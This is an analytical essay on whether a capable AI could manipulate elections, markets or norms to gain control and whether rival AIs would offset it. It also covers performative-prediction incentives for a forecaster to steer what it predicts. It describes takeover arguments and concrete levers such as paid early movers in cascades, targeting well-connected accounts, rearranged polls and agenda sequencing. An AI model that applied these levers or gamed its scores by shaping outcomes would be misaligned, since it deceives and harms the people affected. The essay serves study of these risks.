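# Could a highly capable AI manipulate groups to control social outcomes, and would rivals stop it?

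## What exactly is claimed, and what is the counter-claim?

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk, meaning harm from AI on the scale of a whole society, have described several ways a very capable system might gain power, including through new weapons, computer break-ins and social manipulation. A system that understood groups well enough might sway an election, a market or a public norm with a well-chosen intervention, and gain money, allies or authority as a result. Sceptics reply that many parties already have a stake in elections, markets and norms, and that these parties would use their own AI to push back.

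A few terms recur on both sides. A bank with nervous depositors can illustrate most of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do by giving them reasons or evidence they can inspect | The bank shows depositors its audited accounts |
| Manipulation | Changing what people believe or do by means that bypass or corrupt their judgement, such as deception or faked popularity | Someone betting against the bank circulates a fake photograph of a queue at its door |
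| Group dynamics | The ways in which each person's behaviour depends on what others in the group do or seem to do | A depositor withdraws her savings because her neighbours have |
| Social outcome | A result that many people's choices produce together | The run on the bank |
| Strategic actor | Someone who chooses with an eye to what others will do and changes course when they do | A depositor who trusts the bank hurries there anyway, because he expects others to panic |
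| Equilibrium | A state in which no actor gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs | Everyone leaves the money in, and nobody gains by being the only one to take it out |
| Headroom | The gap between the best that humans now do at a task and the best that is possible | Tic-tac-toe has none, since a careful person already plays it perfectly; forecasting bank runs may have a good deal |

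The manipulator is the actor, human or AI, that tries to bring about the social outcome it wants. A rival is any other actor, human or AI, that wants a different outcome and can work toward it.

The line between persuasion and manipulation is close to one that El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) drew for chatbot output in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, because a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same session.

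Their definitions concern what a system tells its user, but in a group, people also influence one another. The fake photograph needs to fool only the first few depositors. Later depositors see a real queue and conclude, correctly, that people are withdrawing their money. A manipulator can therefore influence most of a crowd while deceiving only a small part of it.

### Bostrom's superpower

The best-known source of the claim is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation covers rhetoric, trickery and modelling people's psychology. A system could use it to talk its keepers into giving it internet access, to recruit human helpers, or to persuade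 states and organisations to take some course of action.

Most of this concerns individuals, such as a gatekeeper, an accomplice or an official. Bostrom also mentions scenarios in which a system hijacks political processes, subtly manipulates financial markets or biases flows of information, which are much closer to steering a group. He adds that such methods may be needlessly slow for a machine that could build its own infrastructure. The idea that an AI might gain control mainly by influencing group behaviour is therefore more an extension of his chapter than its thesis.

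In *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts summarises his test for a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. In the book, Bostrom applies that exact wording to self-improvement, technology research and economic productivity. For social manipulation, he requires that the skill be high compared with the skills of other agents, including both strategic rivals and the people the system wants to influence. He concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any one time.

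So competition is part of the definition. A system could be a far better manipulator than any human and still lack the superpower, if other systems were about as good or if its audience had grown wary. The claim that a system with the superpower would prevail over its rivals is therefore nearly a tautology. It is still an open question whether any system will ever have that kind of advantage over everyone else. Bostrom thought this likely if one project went from roughly human ability to far beyond it before others could catch up, which is why he gave so much weight to the speed of AI progress.

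Readers disagreed early on about whether such a skill could exist. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant pictured a system that studies a person's internet activity and works out what to tell them to get the behaviour it wants. Another objected that this was pressure on an individual's pains and pleasures, with nothing social about it. A sceptic argued that the Soviet Union's long campaigns of influence abroad had achieved next to nothing, though his reading of the history was immediately disputed. I think the objection about individuals dismisses the idea too quickly, but the distinction behind it is sound. Being able to influence one person does not automatically mean being able to control an outcome that depends on how thousands of people react to one another.

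### The argument for control

Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Leverage: group outcomes can turn on small interventions.
2. Skill: a capable AI could find those interventions and make them.
3. Motive: the system's goal, or its training, would reward doing so.
4. Persistence: nobody would undo the effect in time.

An AI with leverage and skill could disturb a social outcome, and a motive gives a reason to expect that it would. To control the outcome, the AI also needs its effect to persist, because it gains little from a push that others soon reverse. Support for leverage comes mostly from research on tipping points and on cascades, in which people ignore their own information and follow those who acted before them.

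How quickly rivals would have to stop a manipulator depends on the harm in question. World domination would require a lasting effect. But *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower bar, a "major strategic advantage", which means enough technological or other advantage "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Its example is an AI that acts too early and fails to take over, but still kills hundreds of millions of people. By that standard, a manipulator need not hold its gains for long, just as a false rumour can ruin a bank even if it is disproved a few days later.

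AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (the "x" stands for "existential") presents a slower form of the argument, with no decisive push. Its premise is that AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions. It predicts that people will then hand most decisions to these systems, which will also take over others without being given them, because their superior judgement will let them manipulate situations. AI Impacts also list the objection that people do not generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them. That is true of calculators and route planners, but it is less reassuring about systems that negotiate, advise and campaign, because their work is to influence what people decide.

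### The argument from rivals

The reply also has four premises.

1. Stake: others care about the same outcomes.
2. Tools: they have comparable tools.
3. Response: they notice the push and respond.
4. Offset: their responses cancel it, or nearly so.

All four are about whether an AI's control would last. Someone who accepts the reply can grant that crowds tip easily, that an AI could find the tipping points, and that it would have every incentive to use them, and still expect no lasting control. So an experiment with one AI persuader and no opponent, however striking its result, measures the AI's skill but doesn't help settle whether its control would last.

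Grace (2022) makes the counter-claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She imagines a world full of highly capable AI in which "much better ads are soon met by much better immune responses". In that world, superb virtual prosecutors face superb virtual defence attorneys, and verdicts come out as before. Companies try new strategies against each other for a few rounds, until everyone recognises them and a new equilibrium forms.

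She was describing what the world might look like if the tasks that matter had little headroom. Her own guess was that they have a lot, though she did not think this obvious. The passage is conditional, so people who cite it as a forecast overstate her claim. The phrase "immune responses" covers two things. Audiences can become harder to influence without any organised opponent, as when readers learn to skip advertisements. A rival can also mount a campaign in the other direction, which requires money, tools and a motive.

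Grace argued that an advanced AI should be compared with people who can use the latest AI, rather than with people who have none, which is the usual comparison. For example, an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who could use an image generator. She did expect independent AI agents to keep a substantial lead in some kinds of work, namely rapid interaction with humans and quickly changing strategic situations. These exceptions weaken her argument here, because manipulating a group consists largely of such work.

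Rivals may not always need tools that match the AI's. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant worried about a trading AI that gathered a large share of the world's wealth. Another answered that governments would close the electronic markets before they tolerated such dominance, and would make people buy shares in person and on paper. Those who set the rules can stop an AI they can't outcompete, but only if they notice in time and agree that stopping it is worth the disruption.

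Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a more recent version of the reply in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, and in one of its endings AI kills almost everyone by 2030. Buterin objected that in the scenario the leading AI's powers grow rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He proposed countering a super-persuader with a less uniform information environment and a personal AI that runs on the user's own device and is loyal to that user. The super-persuader would then face a person assisted by an AI only slightly less capable than itself.

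Buterin conceded that universal adoption on a short timescale was unlikely, but thought it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the critical decisions. That may be enough when a few people decide the matter, but it would do little in a bank run or an election, where large numbers of people decide the outcome. He also accepted that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else at least somewhat keeps up.

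The replies he received disputed the tools and response premises. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, pointed out that in the scenario's bad ending nobody has learned to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy analyser to hand out. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that AI systems allied with the attacker would supply the defensive technology in that world, and could provide poor versions or none. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, asked under Kokotajlo's post where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

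Yudkowsky's question is the most troubling of the three here because it depends only on defences tending to arrive after the damage, not on a superintelligence or a conspiracy of machines. Grace used the word "soon", and much of the dispute is about how soon.

### Three versions of the manipulator

People who discuss "an AI that manipulates society" may have any of three things in mind, and the premises carry different weight in each.

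Bostrom's manipulator is an AI with its own aims. For it to gain control, all four premises of the argument must hold. The motive premise is demanding here, because the AI must have a goal that its makers did not intend and that is long-term enough to make a long scheme worthwhile. Grace doubted that this would be typical. She could imagine systems that try to win an election for a party, or to make a supermarket chain profitable, without using every possible means. The persistence premise is also demanding, since nearly everyone is a potential rival, starting with the company that runs the AI and can switch it off.

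An AI that serves a human client doesn't need goals of its own. The client, such as a political party, government, firm or intelligence service, already wants a particular outcome, so the AI only has to be skilled and obedient. The claim then depends on whether the client's advantage would last. The counter-claim that rivals would stop the AI is most plausible here, because if one side can buy such a tool, the other can usually buy something similar. It is less plausible when the client has exclusive access to a much better system, or when its opponents are too poor or too scattered to hire one.

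A system can also steer people without planning to, as a by-product of its training. For example, a video recommender trained to maximise viewing time might come to favour material that makes viewers' tastes narrower and easier to serve. The motive premise then requires only that training rewards the steering, whether or not anything in the system represents it as a goal. The skill premise also requires less, because trial and error over millions of users can find what works without any theory of how groups behave. Leverage matters less too, because many slight pushes in one direction can have the effect that the argument otherwise needs from a single well-chosen push.

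In this last case, it is harder to judge whether the influence would persist. Rivals may fail to respond because they see only a gradual change in what people like, with no opponent behind it. But once somebody traces the change to its source, no hidden schemer will resist the correction. The company can change what it trains the system to maximise, if it is willing to lose the viewing time.

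## How can a small push change what a whole group does?

Leverage, the first of the four premises in the argument for control, has been studied the longest. Sociologists and economists explained decades ago why a small intervention can change a group's behaviour, and experimenters have since tested several of their mechanisms on people. The mechanisms differ in how large a push they need and how long its effect should last.

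### Thresholds

The simplest model comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It covers choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where what a person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before they join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while a cautious person may want 80 others on the street first, because the police are less likely to arrest any one member of a large crowd.

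Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51.

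The second crowd is one person short of a full riot. If somebody sends in a single hired rioter, two people are rioting, so both people with threshold 2 join them, and then everyone else follows. Removing one person can also stop a riot from spreading. In the first crowd, somebody could do this by leading away the person with threshold 1, but they would have to act before the window breaks, because in this simple version of the model nobody leaves a riot after joining it.

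Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and let r(t) be the share rioting at time t. The share rioting one step later is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below roughly 12.2, at most about six people riot. Once it passes that point, the number jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold is the same in both cases, so measuring only the average would not reveal the difference.

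Granovetter showed that the fine balance in these examples is easily upset. If a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99% and crowds of 100 form at random, 37% of crowds contain nobody with a threshold of zero, so no riot starts. In another 14%, one person starts and nobody joins. More than half of the crowds therefore never get past one rioter. He and his colleagues also ran simulations in which people gave more weight to their friends than to strangers. The riot of 100 usually collapsed, most often to a single rioter, while the one-person riot rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

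Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how people behave makes Granovetter's model less sensitive to small differences in their thresholds. If people sometimes join a little earlier than their threshold implies, someone may fill the gap that would have stopped the riot. A real crowd may therefore have fewer people who can each decide the outcome than the crowd in Granovetter's example, and a manipulator would have to know a good deal about its members to find them.

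### Cascades

People in the square watch each other because rioting is safer when more people join in. People also watch each other to learn, as when a visitor picks the busier of two restaurants. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that learning this way can lead people to the wrong choice even if everyone reasons perfectly.

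In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as farmers deciding whether to plant a new kind of seed that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each farmer has some private evidence, such as results from a small trial plot, that points the right way with probability p. Each can see what earlier farmers did, but not what evidence they had. A farmer who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

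Suppose p = 0.6 and the seed is good. The first farmer follows his own evidence. The second can work out what that evidence was, so she makes the same choice if hers points the same way and flips a coin if it doesn't.

| First two farmers | How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both plant | The first has good news (0.6). The second has good news too (0.6), or has bad news and the coin favours planting (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
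| Both refuse | The first has bad news (0.4). The second has bad news too (0.4), or has good news and the coin goes against it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3) | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| They differ | Their evidence conflicts, and the coin sides with the second farmer's own | 0.24 |

If both have refused, the third farmer refuses too, whatever his trial plot showed. The first farmer's trial certainly went badly and the second's probably did, and together those results outweigh a good result of his own. The fourth farmer knows that the third would have refused either way, so she learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. She refuses, and so does everyone after her, in a cascade. If the first two farmers both plant, a cascade of planting starts in the same way. If they differ, their choices cancel out and the third farmer starts afresh with the same odds.

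The chance that a cascade is wrong is therefore 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%. A farmer who looked only at his own plot would be wrong 40% of the time, so the village does hardly better than one person. If a hundred farmers had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten farmers is 0.24 to the fifth power, or less than one in a thousand.

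A manipulator who wants the good seed to fail can pay the first two farmers to refuse it. Suppose the third farmer takes those refusals as real and gets good news from his own plot. The probability of two refusals followed by good news is 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 if the seed is bad, and 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 if it is good. He concludes that the seed is more likely to be bad and refuses it, as does everyone after him. The two paid refusals have raised the chance of the wrong outcome from 37% to 100%. If the manipulator pays only the first farmer, the second refuses with probability 0.7, and otherwise the process starts again, so the chance of a wrong cascade is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.37, or about 81%. These figures change if later farmers suspect that the refusals were paid for, as a later section explains.

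People have long been paid to act first so that others will follow. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) cites claques, whom theatres hired to applaud or heckle, and shill bidders, who place fake bids for a seller. A respected first mover is even more useful to a manipulator. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if the first person is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, the second defers immediately and everyone else follows. A manipulator may therefore need to win over only one local expert.

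The effect is easy to produce, but also easy to undo. Nobody after the second farmer adds any information, so a cascade with a million followers rests on no more evidence than one with three. Even a public report slightly less reliable than one farmer's trial plot can make the next farmer consult her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private evidence is right 75% of the time, a population of 1,000 with no public reports ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one report per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

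They also describe a similar case in a New Mexico village, where hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share of growers using the hybrid rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947. Two years later the share was 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse.

### Committed minorities

Some kinds of conformity get stronger as they spread. The more people drive on the right, the more reason each driver has to do the same, regardless of personal preference. Such a convention is an equilibrium because anyone who departs from it alone is worse off, and two early movers would hardly weaken it.

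Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many people it takes to change a group's convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and both typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and didn't know the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

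In five groups, the committed minority was less than 25% of the group, and all five kept the old name. By the end, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players in these groups were using the new one. In the other five groups, the minority made up between 25% and 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players ended up using the new name. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, one extra member of the minority made the difference between failure and success.

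In the researchers' model, a quarter is enough because players remember only their last dozen or so encounters and choose the name that would have paid best over them. A player who meets the new name a quarter of the time should keep the old one, but by chance some players meet a run of confederates and switch. When the minority is small, these players soon meet enough people using the old name to switch back. When it is large enough, they convert others before that happens. Longer memories raise the tipping point, but in the model it stays well below half even for people who remember more than 100 encounters.

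The players had no attachment to a name they had invented minutes earlier, and the researchers stress that 25% is not a universal figure. When they biased simulated players towards the existing convention, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but we can't infer from a simulation what it would take to change a religious practice or a party loyalty.

A quarter of a population is a large push compared with the one in the seed market. In a town of 100,000, it means 25,000 people who never give in. This is easier online, where one operator can run many accounts, and Centola and colleagues point to reports that the Chinese government has paid people to steer discussion on social media anonymously. AI swarms, in which coordinated agents pose as separate people, would make it easier still. But the result of this greater effort should last. Once most players use the new name, a player who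 goes back to the old one loses money, so the convention continues without the confederates.

### Who sees whom

People see their friends, their colleagues and the accounts they follow, and these are a skewed sample of the population. Popular people are overrepresented because they appear in many other people's circles. Suppose one woman in an office of ten is friends with all nine colleagues, and each of them is friends only with her. The average member of the office has 1.8 friends. But if you pick a friendship at random and then pick one of the two people in it, that person has 5 friends on average. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (Lerman, 2024) gives the general formula: the gap between the two averages equals the variance in the number of friends divided by the mean, which here is 5.76 / 1.8 = 3.2.

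Suppose that in a group of ten people, nine have only one friend, the tenth member. If she takes up smoking, only one person in ten smokes, but the other nine have only smokers for friends. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* and measured how large it can get. In one of their examples, three people in a network of 14 are "active", meaning they have some trait or behaviour. If the right three are active, each of the other 11 sees that at least half of their neighbours are active, but with a different three, nobody sees this. If people adopt a behaviour when at least half of their neighbours have it, it spreads to everyone in the first case and doesn't spread in the second.

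The researchers also simulated networks of 10,000 people in which a few members had very many connections. With only 5% of members active, between 60% and 80% could see that most of their neighbours were active, provided that the active members were the well-connected ones and that well-connected members were linked mainly to people with few connections. In a real network of political blogs, up to 60% or 70% could see an active majority among their neighbours when 20% were active. The effect was weaker among physicists who had written papers together, where well-connected people tend to know each other.

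Lerman and colleagues calculated what people would see, but did not observe whether anyone changed their behaviour as a result. Still, perceptions on actual platforms seem to be distorted in this way. Lerman's later review describes social media research in which some viral topics looked up to four times as popular to users as they were.

A manipulator would therefore gain most by recruiting the people with the most connections. Finding the best possible set of people is hard in principle. According to *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026), deciding whether a network allows the illusion for a chosen share of its members is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This probably offers little protection, because a manipulator doesn't need the best set. The simulations produced large illusions just by shifting the active trait toward people with more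 connections.

A network's layout can also favour one side of a vote. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) describes a voting game with 2,520 people, played in groups of 24 split into two equal parties. For four minutes, players could change their intended vote while watching a poll of a few other players. They earned the most if their own party finished with more than 60% of the votes, less if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. A player whose side seemed to be losing therefore had a reason to vote for the other party.

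In the neutral version, every poll covered three players from each party. The researchers then rearranged who appeared in whose poll, while keeping the number of viewers equal for every player. This resembles drawing electoral districts. If a poll covers six players, four from one party are enough to project a win for that party, and a fifth or sixth would add nothing. A party gains when its members form slim majorities in many polls and its opponents are concentrated in polls where they already have a majority. In two further versions, the researchers used bots that never changed their vote.

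| Version of the game | Average vote share of the favoured party | Games that reached a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral polls | None favoured | 55% |
| Layout favours one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Layout helps both parties equally | None favoured | 15% |
| Bots help both parties equally | None favoured | 0% |

The layout alone gave one of two equal-sized parties 57% of the vote on average, and as much as 67% in a single game. The bots moved votes less, and their effect on which party won was not statistically significant. In simulations of larger networks, a well-placed party could win most of the votes against a party twice its size, but no experiment with human players has confirmed that result.

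In the versions where both parties used the same method, each side's effort cancelled the other's advantage, as the argument from rivals predicts, but the group lost most or all of its ability to decide anything. Grace imagined superb prosecutors and superb defence attorneys producing the same verdicts as before, but the equivalent result in this game was a hung jury. That result would suit a manipulator who only wanted to keep the group from acting.

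### Songs and upvotes

In two well-known online experiments, people behaved more as they would have anyway than players do in a laboratory game, where the stakes and rules are set for them.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting at zero. In every world, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose alone. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another, so success was also hard to predict. Both effects were stronger when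 the site listed songs by popularity than when it scattered them over a grid, so whoever designs the page has some influence over how strongly people follow each other. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from a different pool of participants.

Chance produced the early leads in those worlds. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts produced them on purpose by reversing the popularity ranking. Many songs falsely shown as popular then became popular, because later visitors downloaded what seemed to be hits. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, so a record company that faked the charts might gain market share but shrink the market.

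Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tried a much smaller push on a news site where readers vote on each other's comments. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. They found in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) that a planted upvote made readers 32% more likely to give a positive rating and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. Planted downvotes had no such effect. Taylor explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that some readers added their own downvotes while others voted the comment back up, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

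Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame ran a similar experiment on 93,019 posts on the discussion site Reddit. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that one random vote soon after posting had a large effect on a post's score four days later.

The response to downvotes shows that a crowd can resist a push without any organised rival. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explores how such resistance might spread. If enough people ignore the ranking and choose what they think best, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option can regain the lead. Readers of the news site apparently corrected unfair downvotes in this way but seldom corrected undeserved upvotes, so a manipulator's upvotes were more likely to last.

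Raising a comment's score by 25% is far from controlling an election. But the researchers added their votes to comments at random, while a skilled manipulator would choose the comments where a vote would count most. The experiment also didn't include people who wanted other comments to win, whom a manipulator would face.

### Setting the agenda

Someone who controls the order in which a group votes may not need to influence any voter. Suppose a committee of three has money for one project, and its members rank the options as follows.

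| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Road | School |
| Ben | Road | School | Park |
| Cara | School | Park | Road |

Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing between a park, a road and a school. Ann and Cara prefer the park to the road, Ann and Ben prefer the road to the school, and Ben and Cara prefer the school to the park. Every option therefore loses to one of the others in a majority vote. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, she can pick the result by choosing which two go first. To get the park, she starts with the road against the school. The road wins, and then loses to the park. To get the road, she starts with the school against the park, and to get the school, she starts with the park against the road.

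The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chair's power over the agenda can be almost unlimited. His theorem concerns options that vary in two or more ways, such as budgets that divide money between schools and roads and leave the rest to taxpayers. Each voter has an ideal budget and prefers budgets closer to it. Unless there is a budget that no other can beat in a majority vote, which is rare, a chain of majority votes leads from any budget to any other. The chair can start with a sensible compromise and end with a budget that every voter thinks is worse, even though a majority voted for each step. Finding the chain requires knowledge of what the voters want and some calculation, and a capable AI could supply both.

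McKelvey's voters choose whichever of the two options in front of them they like better, without considering what comes next. Voters who look ahead are harder to lead. In the chair's plan to get the park chosen, the first vote is between the road and the school. Ben can see that the road would then lose to the park, his last choice, while the school would beat the park. So he votes for the school, although he likes the road better. Cara also votes for the school, and it wins.

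If the chair knows that the members look ahead, she can still get the park by putting it against the school first and leaving the road until last. So with three options in a circle, foresight can defeat a particular plan, but it doesn't reduce her power. Foresight helps when there are more options. For example, the options might also include a smaller park that costs as much as the full-sized one and that every member ranks just below it. If the members don't look ahead, the chair can put the full-sized park against the school, the winner against the road, and the winner of that against the smaller park. The school beats the full-sized park, the road beats the school, and the smaller park beats the road. The committee has chosen the smaller park, though all three members prefer the full-sized one.

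No agenda of this kind can bring about that result if the members look ahead. In 1984 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed more generally that, with such voters, the chair can never reach an option that another option "covers", meaning that the other option beats it and everything it beats. The full-sized park covers the smaller one. When voters are choosing among budgets, the remaining options usually lie fairly close to the middle of what the voters want. The chair keeps some power but can no longer get any outcome she likes. Looking ahead requires voters to know each other's preferences well enough to predict later votes, and voters in an electorate of millions seldom do.

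### Which pushes need an unsuspecting group?

In all of these cases except agenda control, a small push has a large effect because people watch each other. Agenda control works best when voters ignore one another, and is much less effective when they consider what the others will do.

Whether a push also needs deceit depends largely on why people are watching each other. The farmers, the music fans and the readers of the news site treated other people's choices as evidence of quality, and that evidence is worthless once they know somebody faked it. A farmer who learns that the first two refusals were paid for has good reason to rely on her own trial plot again.

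Exposing a manipulator does much less to stop him when other people's behaviour changes what is in one's own interest. Two hired rioters draw police attention as much as two sincere ones would, so a person who is willing to riot once two others do may join them even if he knows who paid them. In the naming game, exposure might help the manipulator. If players learn that a quarter of the group will never give up the new name, they can see that they will lose about a quarter of their rounds by sticking to the old one and none if they all switch. Centola and colleagues did not test a group that knew about the confederates, so this is a guess.

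The majority illusion and the rearranged polls both work without any false statements. The smoker's nine colleagues are right that their only friend smokes, and are wrong only if they assume she is typical. In the version of the voting game without bots, every poll accurately showed real players' intentions, so a search for fake accounts would have found nothing to remove.

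## Why would a system rewarded for performance start steering people?

The motive premise can hold even if the system has no desire for power, as in the earlier example of a video recommender that narrows its viewers' tastes. The same incentive can arise when a company scores a system only on how accurately it predicts what people will do. Greater accuracy raises the score equally whether the system achieves it by learning more about people or by making them easier to predict.

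*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics of how acting on a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. In one of its examples, a bank judges a loan applicant likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### A forecast that ruins banks

A hypothetical agency publishes the probability, p, that a certain kind of bank will fail within the year. Even if the agency publishes 0%, 20% of these banks fail. Each ten-point increase in the forecast frightens enough depositors to raise the failure rate by seven percentage points, so the chance of failure is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p. At the end of the year, the agency receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between its forecast and the result, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

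| Published forecast | Share of banks that fail | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 34% | 0.24 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The agency gets its best score by announcing that failure is certain. Out of every ten banks, nine then fail, seven of them because of the announcement. Even an agency that knew the original 20% rate and kept its forecast secret would do worse, with an average penalty of 0.16.

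In the general theory, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that results once people act on the model's predictions. The performative risk, PR(θ), is the model's average loss on D(θ), which in this example is the average penalty in the table. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). Here the optimal forecast is 100%. The stable forecast is 67%, because two thirds of the banks fail when the agency publishes it, so the agency sees no reason in its records to change it.

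Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. If the agency first forecasts that 20% of the banks will fail, 34% fail, so it forecasts 34% the next year. Then 44% fail, then 51%, and the forecasts climb towards 67%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. In this example, the last condition means that each extra percentage point in the forecast must add less than one point to the failure rate. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), researchers have since shown that retraining can reach stable points with neural networks too.

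Retraining has made things much worse than silence would have, but it doesn't lead to the forecast of 100%. On the records from a year when the agency published 67% and a third of the banks survived, that forecast would earn a penalty of 0.33. To discover that the penalty falls to 0.10, the agency has to publish the forecast or work out how depositors would react. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, separate the two effects:

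PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here φ is the model already in use. The first term is the new model's loss on existing data, and the bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on people. Learning means lowering the first term, and steering means lowering the second. For a switch from 67% to 100%, the two terms are 0.33 and −0.23.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable models can be far from optimal and develops ways to find the optimum directly. That helps whoever wants the lowest loss, but an agency that found the optimum would be a disaster for the depositors in this example.

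Steering often improves a forecaster's score much less. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it would land heads 60% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each extra point in the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is 63% and the optimal one is 70%, although the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time. The exaggeration lowers the average loss by about 1%. Steering can also mean false reassurance. If a forecast of 100% brought down only 70% of the banks, the agency would score best by publishing 0%, and a fifth of the banks would fail without warning.

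### The machine everyone listens to

Depositors also watch each other, so more than one forecast can come true. Suppose each depositor withdraws if more than half are forecast to withdraw. Either forecast, that nobody will withdraw or that everybody will, is then correct. A correct forecast meets the condition that ended Granovetter's riots, F(r) = r, where r is now the forecast instead of the number already rioting. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, economists proved in 1954 that at least one correct forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

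In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine to predict everything as accurately as possible, and its staff argue about what it will do to the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists some of their worries. One worry is that people will invest and vote according to the machine's predictions, so it will shape the markets and elections it forecasts. Another is that optimising for accuracy will favour a world that is easier to predict.

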